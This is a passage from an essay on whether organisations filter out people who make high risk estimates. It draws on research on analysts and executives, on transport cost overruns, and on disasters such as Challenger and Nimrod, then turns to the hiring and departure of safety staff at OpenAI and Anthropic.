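For risk estimates, punishing pessimism may be a more serious problem than rewarding optimism. In the lab of 100 people described earlier, fifty put the risk of a catastrophe at 2%, thirty at 10% and twenty at 30%, for an average of 10%. If the lab gave its fifty least worried people twice as much say as everyone else, the weighted average would fall to 7.3%. If it ignored the twenty most worried, the average would fall to 5%. A few high estimates often account for much of the average, because estimates can't go below zero but can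 go far above the typical figure. A penalty also discourages the people most likely to object. For example, a credit analyst who wants to be safe can wait for S&P to downgrade a company first, so investors get the warning late.

### Chief executives

Research on chief executives comes closer to measuring what people believe, because it tracks what they do with their own money. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which gain value when the share price rises. An executive's salary and career already depend on the company, so a cautious one should cash in valuable options early. Researchers class executives who hold on to such options as overconfident. This measure is imperfect because some of them may have good reasons to expect the price to rise.

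The slides for *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* describe a sample of 3,188 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1994 and 2011. A company that promoted from within typically had about four plausible candidates, each with a 25% chance of getting the job if all else was equal. A candidate who was one standard deviation more confident had a 30% chance. Hong and Kubik found a much larger advantage for the most optimistic analysts, though the two figures are not directly comparable.

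Boards sometimes have good reasons to appoint overconfident executives. In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, an earlier version of the research, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) found that mature, low-risk companies tended to appoint them and gained value when they did, perhaps because these companies needed someone willing to take more risk. Busy or entrenched boards also favoured overconfident candidates, who brought no significant gain or loss in value. On average, overconfident appointees were neither better nor worse for a company's value than others. Shareholders therefore had little reason to object, but a company's share value doesn't include most of the harm it might do to other people.

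Appointing an overconfident chief executive can also influence later appointments. *Behavioral Corporate Finance* (Guenzel and Malmendier, 2020) cites an estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident chief financial officer. A chief financial officer who was not overconfident might have questioned an expensive plan.

Boards correct for overconfidence in some circumstances. Li and Tong (2022), in *Who shall succeed?*, classified executives as overconfident, rational or diffident. Boards tended to choose a successor of the same type when a chief executive retired normally, but a rational one when they had dismissed the chief executive, whatever the predecessor's type. They also tended to choose rational successors when the company's own business was in decline or when it was changing its strategy.

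In a working paper on the same question, *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, Li and Tong examined 1,063 successions, 356 of them after a dismissal. The correction was weaker when the board promoted someone from within. They attribute this to departing chief executives, who had often surrounded themselves with like-minded managers and so left the board few rational candidates. They also found that overconfident executives were more common in innovative industries and more likely to stay there until they retired.

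These findings suggest that optimists are not always promoted. Boards seem able to recognise overconfidence and choose someone else, but they do so mainly after the company is in visible trouble.

### Infrastructure projects

Organisations also choose among projects, and a project with a favourable forecast has a better chance of going ahead. Large infrastructure projects often do worse than forecast. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) compares forecasts with outcomes for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than was forecast at the decision to build, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Nine in ten projects went over budget, and cost forecasts did not improve over the 70 years of data. In a second set of 208 projects, rail lines carried on average 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, while roads carried 9.5% more traffic.

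The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France is one of Flyvbjerg's examples. Eurotunnel, its private owner, told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget, and revenues were half the forecast.

Flyvbjerg considers three explanations for such errors. Forecasters might make honest technical mistakes, be sincerely too optimistic, or deliberately misstate the figures to get a project approved. He rejects honest mistakes because they should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates and should shrink as methods improve. He also doubts that sincere optimism is the main cause, since a whole profession would have had to keep fooling itself for decades.

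The remaining explanation is deliberate misstatement, for which Flyvbjerg has some direct evidence. He and the consultancy Cowi interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. "You will often as a planner know the real costs," one planner told them, but it was difficult to pass this on to politicians who knew that high costs would reduce the chance of national funding. Martin Wachs had found much the same in American transit planning. Flyvbjerg argues that if promoters compete for money in this way, the result is the "survival of the un-fittest", in which the projects with the most understated costs and the most exaggerated benefits win funding and later turn out worst.

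The planners in these interviews believed one figure and passed on another, which is filtered reporting. But even if every planner were honest, selection could also produce overruns through the winner's curse. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that when forecasts influence which projects go ahead, those projects will cost more and deliver less than forecast, even if the forecasts are unbiased.

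A simple example shows that the effect could be large. Suppose a government can afford one of ten rail lines. Each would bring the same benefits and actually cost €1 billion, and honest cost estimates have a standard deviation of 20%. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about €690 million. If the government builds that line, it will pay about 44% more than forecast, which is close to Flyvbjerg's average for rail. With three lines to choose from, the overrun would be about 20%. Real projects differ in their true costs and benefits, which would make the effect smaller.

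Two of Flyvbjerg's arguments look weaker in this light. Errors among the projects that governments build can fall mostly in one direction even if errors among all proposals do not. The lack of improvement over 70 years is also weaker evidence, because forecasters whose estimates are right on average for all proposals have no bias to correct, though more precise forecasts would still reduce the overruns. The interviews remain good evidence that some planners knowingly passed on figures that were too low, but they cannot show how much of the average overrun this explains. It is also unclear why selection alone would lead to such poor passenger forecasts for rail but not to inflated traffic forecasts for roads, unless traffic forecasts matter less when governments choose roads.

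Eliasson and Fosgerau also disagree with Flyvbjerg's conclusion that decision-makers should not trust the cost-benefit analyses that promoters produce. Using a database of projects, they found that the ratio of benefits to costs remained a useful guide even when both were highly uncertain.

Other critics reject Flyvbjerg's explanations altogether. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked the methods and conclusions of an earlier article by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues. They wrote that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main causes of underestimated costs, as quoted in TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*. Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors (2018) replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* that a sound study must measure every overrun from the same starting point and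 must not drop extreme cases. The starting point matters because projects often grow after approval, so part of an overrun may be the price of building something bigger.

### From earnings forecasts to catastrophes

Accurate forecasters did well in both studies of analysts, and at Moody's accuracy mattered more than pessimism. Employers and clients could reward accuracy because they could see who had been right. The average stock analyst covered about nine companies a year, so a three-year accuracy score was based on nearly thirty results. Someone at an AI lab who estimates the chance of a catastrophe within ten years must wait ten years for a single result. Even mild rewards for optimism or penalties for pessimism could determine who advances if no reward for accuracy offsets them.

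Labs can check some of their staff's judgement sooner, because staff predict what the next model will be able to do, or whether a safeguard will withstand attack, and find out within months. A lab could give more weight to people who are often right about these things, as Moody's seems to have done when it promoted accurate analysts who were also somewhat pessimistic. It is uncertain how far skill at these predictions carries over to predicting rare events.

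A lab's incentives partly resemble those of the brokerages and Moody's. A high risk estimate can delay a release, which may make the person who gives it unpopular, just as a low rating can offend a client. But investors read ratings to learn the risk, and they may stop trusting an agency that is often wrong. Most people who use an AI model are not paying for the lab's opinion of its dangers, so a lab would probably lose fewer customers than a rating agency would by underestimating risk.

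Evidence that employers favour commercial optimism does not settle whether AI labs favour low risk estimates. An analyst who is optimistic about a company's earnings expects good news, but someone who is optimistic about an AI lab's business may expect its models to become extremely powerful, and that belief is also a common reason for fearing them. A lab that hires and promotes people who expect rapid progress could therefore end up with staff who are more worried about catastrophe than other engineers are.

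## How were warnings lost in past disasters, and what happened to those who gave them?

An organisation can act on a worried person's estimate only if that person still works there and the estimate reaches whoever makes the decision. Public inquiries into past disasters have traced in detail where warnings stopped and what happened to the people who gave them. This evidence can help distinguish selection from motivated reasoning and filtered reporting, since all three look alike from outside.

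### Why people keep bad news to themselves

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they have little to lose by it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in a 1970 experiment, which Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984) describe in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*. While a participant worked on a task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should phone home about some good or bad news. An accomplice of the experimenters then arrived, posing as the absent participant. Of the 36 participants, 35 mentioned that there was a message. Among those told the news was good, 82% said so, but only 26% of those told it was bad did, even after the accomplice asked what else they knew.

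A follow-up in 1972 varied who came into the room. When it was a bystander, 85% of participants explained that the other person had received a message and whether the news was good or bad. When it was the person concerned, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. This suggests that people discuss bad news more freely with others than with the person it affects. In a company, colleagues could all know about a worry that never reaches the manager whose project it threatens.

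The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) reports that workers at an agency for disabled people took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes experiments in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, people returned more good-news cards than bad-news ones, except in Madrid.

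Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. Most of the earlier experiments suggested that messengers were protecting their own image, but these mainly involved strangers. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine telling a close friend about an exam result. Their reluctance depended much more on fear of upsetting the friend than on fear of blame. But messengers have some reason to fear for themselves. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which an assistant drew a number to decide whether participants won $2, and a colleague only read it out. Participants who lost liked the colleague less than winners did.

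Employees have more at stake than participants in these experiments. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses, and 26 of the 34 gave some sign that colleagues knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it too. The most common fear, mentioned by 30%, was being labelled, for example as a "troublemaker". Others feared damaging relationships (27.5%), thought speaking up would change nothing (25%) or feared punishment, such as losing a job or promotion (22.5%).

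The interviewees were volunteers, and nobody checked whether their concerns were justified. But their answers suggest that willingness to speak up affected who was promoted and who stayed. One chemist said of a biotechnology firm that if you "never said anything controversial, you would move up in the organization". Others described colleagues who gave up and left. Some older studies found that the more employees wanted promotion, the more they filtered what they told their superiors, though Milliken and colleagues call that evidence inconsistent. If the studies are right, companies will tend to promote people who are practised at softening bad news, whatever they privately believe.

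In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence partly to managers' fear of criticism from below and partly to managers' beliefs that staff are self-interested, that senior people know best and that agreement is healthy. Managers who think this way may take silence for consent. Staff can also misjudge the risk of speaking up. If someone dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that the dissent was the reason, and the story may spread whether or not it is true. A company could therefore lose warnings without punishing anyone for giving them.

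A hierarchy with many layers can lose most of the bad news even if each layer withholds only a little. If each of four layers of management passes on 95% of the good news it hears and 80% of the bad, the people at the top will hear 81% of the good news and 41% of the bad.

A clear duty to report may help bad news get through. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers and told them to pass on budget decisions to their subordinates. The students used face-to-face meetings to deliver refusals more often than they used memos or phone calls, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But they were passing bad news down the hierarchy, which is less risky than passing it up.

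### Confidence at a distance

Managers can also be surer of a technology than the people who build it, even if nobody is afraid to speak. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance of nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), which draws on 140 interviews with engineers, officers and defence officials. From this and other research he developed the idea of a "certainty trough". *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes uncertainty as high among those who produce knowledge about a technology, low among those who rely on that knowledge without producing it, and high again among those who are alienated from the technology or committed to a rival one.

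Programme managers usually fall in the middle group. The engineers who work out a missile's accuracy know the assumptions behind the figure and the test results they found hard to explain. A programme manager receives the figure without most of that background, and may have to use it to defend a budget. The people at the far end included Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who favoured bombers and made the unreliability of missiles a campaign issue.

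A reading group's commentary, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the graph mixes the effects of distance from the work with those of politics. Distance may explain why managers are surer than engineers, but Goldwater's doubts owed more to politics. The objection also matters for risk estimates, because a critic's high estimate is not necessarily better informed than a manager's low one. The trough could form without selection, simply because information gets lost on its way to managers, although it would deepen if doubtful managers moved to other programmes.

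Written plans can produce the same false confidence. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for events that organisations had little idea how to handle, such as a huge oil spill or the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear accident. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" because they were unworkable but reassured regulators and the public that somebody was in control. Planners often made them seem plausible by comparing the unfamiliar event to a familiar one, such as a small spill or an ordinary evacuation.

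Alyeska, the consortium that ran Alaska's main oil terminal, had a plan to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the response barge was out of service, and the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive. People who write such a plan need not be lying. They may doubt that it would work and keep quiet, which is filtered reporting, or they may come to believe in it because their organisation needs it to work. Clarke's evidence is mostly about why organisations produce such plans, and little of it concerns who gets hired to write them.

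### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost.

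Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman asked what could explain management's "fantastic faith in the machinery". Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had found that 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate for mature rockets, and that special care could perhaps bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100.

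NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was right. But the 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were almost as compatible with the engineers' estimate as with the managers', because even at a risk of 1 in 100, the probability of 24 successes in a row was 79%.

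Engineers also disagreed with each other about the risk of the shuttle's main engines failing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. They were closest to the hardware, so according to the certainty trough they should have been more doubtful than Marshall's engineers. But their employer also sold the engines, which may have affected their estimate more than their closeness to the work did.

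Feynman found that the standards for approving flights had gradually loosened. Several earlier flights had come back with eroded O-rings, though the rings were not designed to erode at all. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as it took to make a test ring fail, and officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The crack would show that the design had already failed, so the bridge would not have a safety factor of three.

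The same thing happened with the turbine blades of the main engines. NASA originally let a part fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. After cracks appeared in the blades, it let them run up to the earliest time at which inspectors had found a crack. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman thought each step had looked logical to the people who took it and that they had "fooled" themselves.

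#### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, recommended in a teleconference that NASA not launch *Challenger* below 12°C (53°F). That was the temperature of the booster joints at the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when gas had blown past the O-rings. The forecast for *Challenger* was below freezing. According to the Rogers Commission's report (1986), George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters there, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

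Thiokol's managers asked for time to confer privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw it was having no effect. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason then polled only the four managers, who agreed to recommend a launch. When the conference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument.

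The engineers weakened their case by leaving flights without O-ring damage out of their charts. One of the flights with damage had taken place in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The Rogers Commission looked at every flight and found damage after only four of the 21 launches at 16°C (61°F) or above, but after all three of the colder launches.

NASA's managers also expected the engineers to prove that a launch would be dangerous, although contractors usually had to show that it would be safe. People worried about a rare event can seldom prove the danger beforehand.

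#### What kind of failure it was

After years studying the shuttle programme's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed safety rules. She had initially suspected them of knowingly breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. She attributes the launch decision to the "normalization of deviance". When the O-rings first behaved unexpectedly, NASA and Thiokol analysed the problem, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The next anomaly looked like the one they had already accepted, so they accepted it too. Engineers, including some who later opposed the launch, took part in these judgements.

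Vaughan's second concept, "structural secrecy", explains why superiors did not intervene. Each level of review received a shorter summary than the one below, so doubts and caveats tended to drop out without anyone deciding to conceal them. In 1985, for example, Mulloy placed a formal restriction on launches because of the joint and then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found no procedure for bringing such waivers to the attention of every level of management.

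In Vaughan's account, mostly the same people worked on the joint throughout and their idea of an acceptable risk changed, so selection played little part. Motivated reasoning may have contributed, because the schedule made it convenient to accept each anomaly, but Vaughan puts more weight on precedent and routine. The commission gave outside pressure a larger role, and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

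The final hours involved other mechanisms. The silence at the end of the conference and the failure to tell the officials in charge were examples of filtered reporting. Mason's poll resembled selection on a very small scale, because it changed the answer by changing who gave it, without any engineer having to change his mind. Feynman offered two explanations for management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. Managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure government funds, or they might have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

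#### The engineers' careers

Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's management in July 1985 that the joint could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. After he testified before the commission, colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave, never returned to the company, and later lectured on engineering ethics. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for his honesty in 1988.

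Thiokol also moved McDonald to a lesser job after he testified. It reversed the decision because members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, and it put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He later became a vice-president. The accident also damaged careers at NASA, where Mulloy and the director of Marshall both retired in 1986. Thiokol's treatment of its engineers could have taught the remaining staff that speaking up could harm their careers, though it came after the disaster and so cannot have caused it.

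### Two banks that replaced their risk officers

Selection is easier to see in two banks, where someone whose job was to warn lost that job before the crisis.

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, the British bank that owned Halifax and Bank of Scotland. Moore said he told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him in late 2004. HBOS gave responsibility for risk to Jo Dawson, whom Moore described as a sales manager with no experience in risk management. In October 2008 the bank nearly collapsed, and it survived only through public money and a takeover by Lloyds TSB.

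Moore made his allegations public in February 2009, in evidence to a parliamentary committee. Crosby resigned the next day as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator, but denied any wrongdoing. KPMG had earlier investigated Moore's complaint at HBOS's request and had not upheld it, though KPMG was also the bank's auditor. Moore said speaking out had ended his career in the City.

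*"An accident waiting to happen"* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' report on the collapse, put the main blame on Crosby, his successor Andy Hornby and the chairman, Lord Stevenson. It also concluded that successive heads of risk lacked expertise and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. Any ambitious head of risk therefore had good reason not to annoy the executives who ran the lending divisions.

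HBOS might have failed even if it had kept Moore. His warnings were mainly about sales to ordinary customers, while most of the losses came from corporate and overseas lending. He was right that the bank grew too fast for its controls, but he had not predicted how it would fail.

Madelyn Antoncic was chief risk officer at Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank. She and Michael Gelband, who ran its trading of bonds and similar assets, warned against taking on so much risk, according to Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Antoncic told the commission that senior people had pushed so hard that "the wheels started to come off". In 2007 Lehman moved her to a government policy post and put its chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, in charge of risk management. Gelband left the bank that year. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008.

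Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that Lehman had exceeded its own risk limits and then raised them. He also found that it had left some of its riskiest property and buyout investments out of its stress tests. He concluded that most of these decisions, even if mistaken, were within the discretion that the law allows in business decisions. He was more critical of accounting transactions that made Lehman's debts look smaller.

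Both cases fit selection better than *Challenger* does, because the person in a key post changed. One replacement can matter a lot if the post carries a veto or regular access to the board. In the lab of 100 people described earlier, losing one person with a 30% risk estimate would lower the average by only about 0.3 percentage points, but if that person ran the safety team, the lab might make very different decisions. To show selection for low risk estimates, we would still need to know that Dawson and O'Meara were less worried than their predecessors when they took over, and not merely less experienced in risk management or easier to work with.

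Lehman also shows a limit of such evidence, because its managers had heard the warnings and measured much of the risk, and to some extent gambled knowingly. Antoncic later became treasurer of the World Bank, so being removed as a risk officer does not necessarily end a career. Another institution may value the record that the former employer disliked.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force missed a fatal defect in its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft without removing anyone. One of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air. The pipe had been a hazard for decades, and it became more dangerous when mid-air refuelling was added later.

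The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case, a document meant to identify an aircraft's hazards and show that the risks are acceptable. BAE Systems wrote it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, judged in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the defect. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable, even though fuel leaks were common in the fleet.

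Haddon-Cave also found that BAE had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and had not told its customer how many remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's project team, which was supposed to supervise both companies, missed these failings.

The assumption that the Nimrod was safe looks like motivated reasoning, since it let everyone finish a tedious task on time, although thirty years of flying would also have reassured people who had nothing to gain. BAE's silence about the open hazards was filtered reporting. There is little sign of selection, and if nobody was going to read the document, a more worried author might only have made it longer. The safety case resembled one of Clarke's fantasy documents, except that a careful engineer could have found the Nimrod's defect by inspecting the aircraft, whereas Clarke's planners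 faced events that nobody knew how to control. An AI lab's risk report could contain the same error if its authors took for granted that the lab would release the model.

### Disasters chosen with hindsight

All these cases have a weakness as evidence, because people study them only after something has gone wrong. Investigators look for warnings and nearly always find some. Nobody holds an inquiry when engineers object, managers overrule them and the flight goes well.

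Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 launches would end in disaster, and that engineers object strongly before 8 of those 10 and before 99 of the 990 that would go well. Inquiries would find that managers had ignored a warning in 80% of disasters. But a manager who hears an objection before a launch faces a risk of only 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. That is far higher than the usual 1% and would easily justify waiting for a warmer day, but it does not show that a manager who sometimes overrules engineers is reckless.

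The same bias affects accounts of the people who gave warnings. Moore and Antoncic are famous because their banks failed. Other banks must have replaced nervous risk officers and prospered, and some of those officers were probably wrong. To learn whether disasters are more likely when risk officers have little power, researchers have to study the banks that survived too.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using signs such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the crisis later had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses. Cautious banks may have both paid their risk officers well and lent more carefully, so the officers may not have caused the better results. But the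 study shows that the pattern at HBOS and Lehman was not simply a product of hindsight.

### An organisation that gave doubters authority

Feynman praised the NASA team that checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group looked for faults as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Such errors had turned up only about six times in all the programming for the shuttle. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they were expensive and the software had such a good record.

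In April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a test dive with 129 people aboard. The US Navy responded by creating SUBSAFE, a programme covering the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface in an emergency. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since 1963 it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification.

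The programme divides authority among three groups, according to *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, an independent technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a third group checks that everyone has complied. A programme manager can choose among the options that the technical authority has approved but cannot overrule it to save time. Claims that a part is safe need what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as test results and inspection records. A good safety history is not enough. The people who want to go to sea have to prove that it is safe, whereas the Thiokol engineers, who opposed the launch, had to prove that it was unsafe.

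These rules make a manager's personal risk estimate less important. An optimist in charge of a submarine's schedule still needs the signature of someone whose career does not depend on that schedule. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle *Columbia* held up SUBSAFE and the Navy's nuclear reactor programme as models for NASA. It noted that leaders of the reactor programme encouraged minority opinions and, when nobody disagreed, considered it management's job to make the opposing case. This directly addresses the silence that Morrison and Milliken describe, because managers cannot treat silence as agreement.

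SUBSAFE has probably prevented some losses, but the number cannot be determined from its record. Submarines improved in other ways after 1963, and *Scorpion* is the only later loss to compare with the certified boats. The Navy also had advantages that many organisations lack. It knew what kind of accident it wanted to prevent, understood the physics of steel and seawater, and could test most components before a voyage. It also would not lose customers to a rival if a submarine stayed in port for another month.

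## Who joins, rises in and leaves AI labs?

No frontier lab appears to have published risk estimates collected confidentially from its applicants, staff and former staff. Outsiders know about selection inside the labs mainly from people who have spoken publicly, many of them just after they resigned. Their accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic differ enough that the two companies may need different explanations.

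### Hiring

An OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao commented on Kovařík's essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. leogao added that those who do join and care a lot often leave, largely because they become very stressed. leogao guessed that the "vast majority" of staff did not regard extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) as a serious prospect, and that probably a majority did not really take AGI seriously either.

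Another commenter was not surprised but called this "insane", since the heads of the labs keep warning about extinction in public, and asked whether a taboo stopped colleagues from discussing it. leogao thought the explanation was more ordinary, because most people treat a job as a job, and the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinion on the future of delivery drones. leogao added that recruits from Google or Amazon tend to stick together and keep their old employer's culture. The reply was that OpenAI had not started out that way. A company in effect filters out worried people if its reputation keeps some from joining and others leave because they feel sidelined.

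One employee's impression of thousands of colleagues could easily be wrong, especially if people rarely discuss extinction at work. But Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, gave a similar account. Nolan reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Both men are worried themselves, and they may set a high standard for what counts as taking the risk seriously.

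OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year leogao had worked there, which makes hiring matter more than it would in a company of stable size. Suppose a lab has 100 staff, 20 of them very worried, and only 5% of its recruits are very worried. If the lab doubles every year, the very worried share falls from 20% to 12.5% after one year and to about 7% after three, even if nobody leaves. In a lab that stayed the same size, the share would fall to 12.5% only if about eight of the twenty left and typical recruits replaced them.

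David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, wrote that he was already among its longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). That fits leogao's figure, since a company that doubles every year for three and a half years grows about elevenfold, and at most 9% of its staff can have been there throughout. At this rate of growth, people who never apply may affect the average view among staff more than people who resign, though resignations get most of the publicity.

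In leogao's account, most of the sorting happens before anyone applies. None of it requires interviewers to turn worried applicants away, and leogao did not describe them doing so.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

In 2024, OpenAI lost many of the senior people who were most worried about AI risk. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May. They had led the Superalignment team, about twenty people working on how to control AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence.

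Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AGI approached. In August he told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and only about 16 remained. He could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for the consequences. He also said that there was a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress.

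Two policy researchers also left OpenAI and publicly criticised it. Fortune (2024) reported in May that Gretchen Krueger had suggested the company was sowing division among its critics and staff. In October Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, wrote that neither it nor any other frontier lab was ready. He left to work on AI policy independently, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason.

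OpenAI lost nearly half of a specialist group within months, which is far more than ordinary turnover and is the best evidence that worried people leave faster. The departures must have changed the average view at OpenAI only slightly, because the group was a tiny part of a company with well over a thousand staff. They could have had a much larger effect on the advice that reached the company's leaders.

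What people say publicly when they leave may also understate their reasons. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their equity. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped this condition in May 2024 after it became public. Anyone who left quietly before then may have had no complaint, or may have kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their equity.

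When someone like Leike moves from one lab to another, the average risk estimate across all labs stays the same, but the gap between the labs widens. Suppose two labs each have 100 staff with the same mix of views, and ten people with risk estimates of 30% move from the first to the second in exchange for ten with estimates of 2%. The first lab's average falls by 2.8 percentage points, and the second's rises by as much. The unchanged overall average is no reassurance if either lab can release a dangerous model alone, because the first lab's staff are now less worried on average.

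### Resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril" from AI and several other crises. He wrote that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", and he mentioned bioterrorism among his concerns, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). He planned to study poetry after leaving.

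Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor", and she feared that OpenAI would eventually exploit it, much as Facebook had exploited what it knew about its users. According to Tech Brew (2026), OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and would not let them influence answers. Hitzig expected commercial pressure to weaken such promises. Her objection concerned privacy and incentives, so it is weak evidence of how likely she thought a catastrophe was. Counts of people who left "over safety" often include cases like this.

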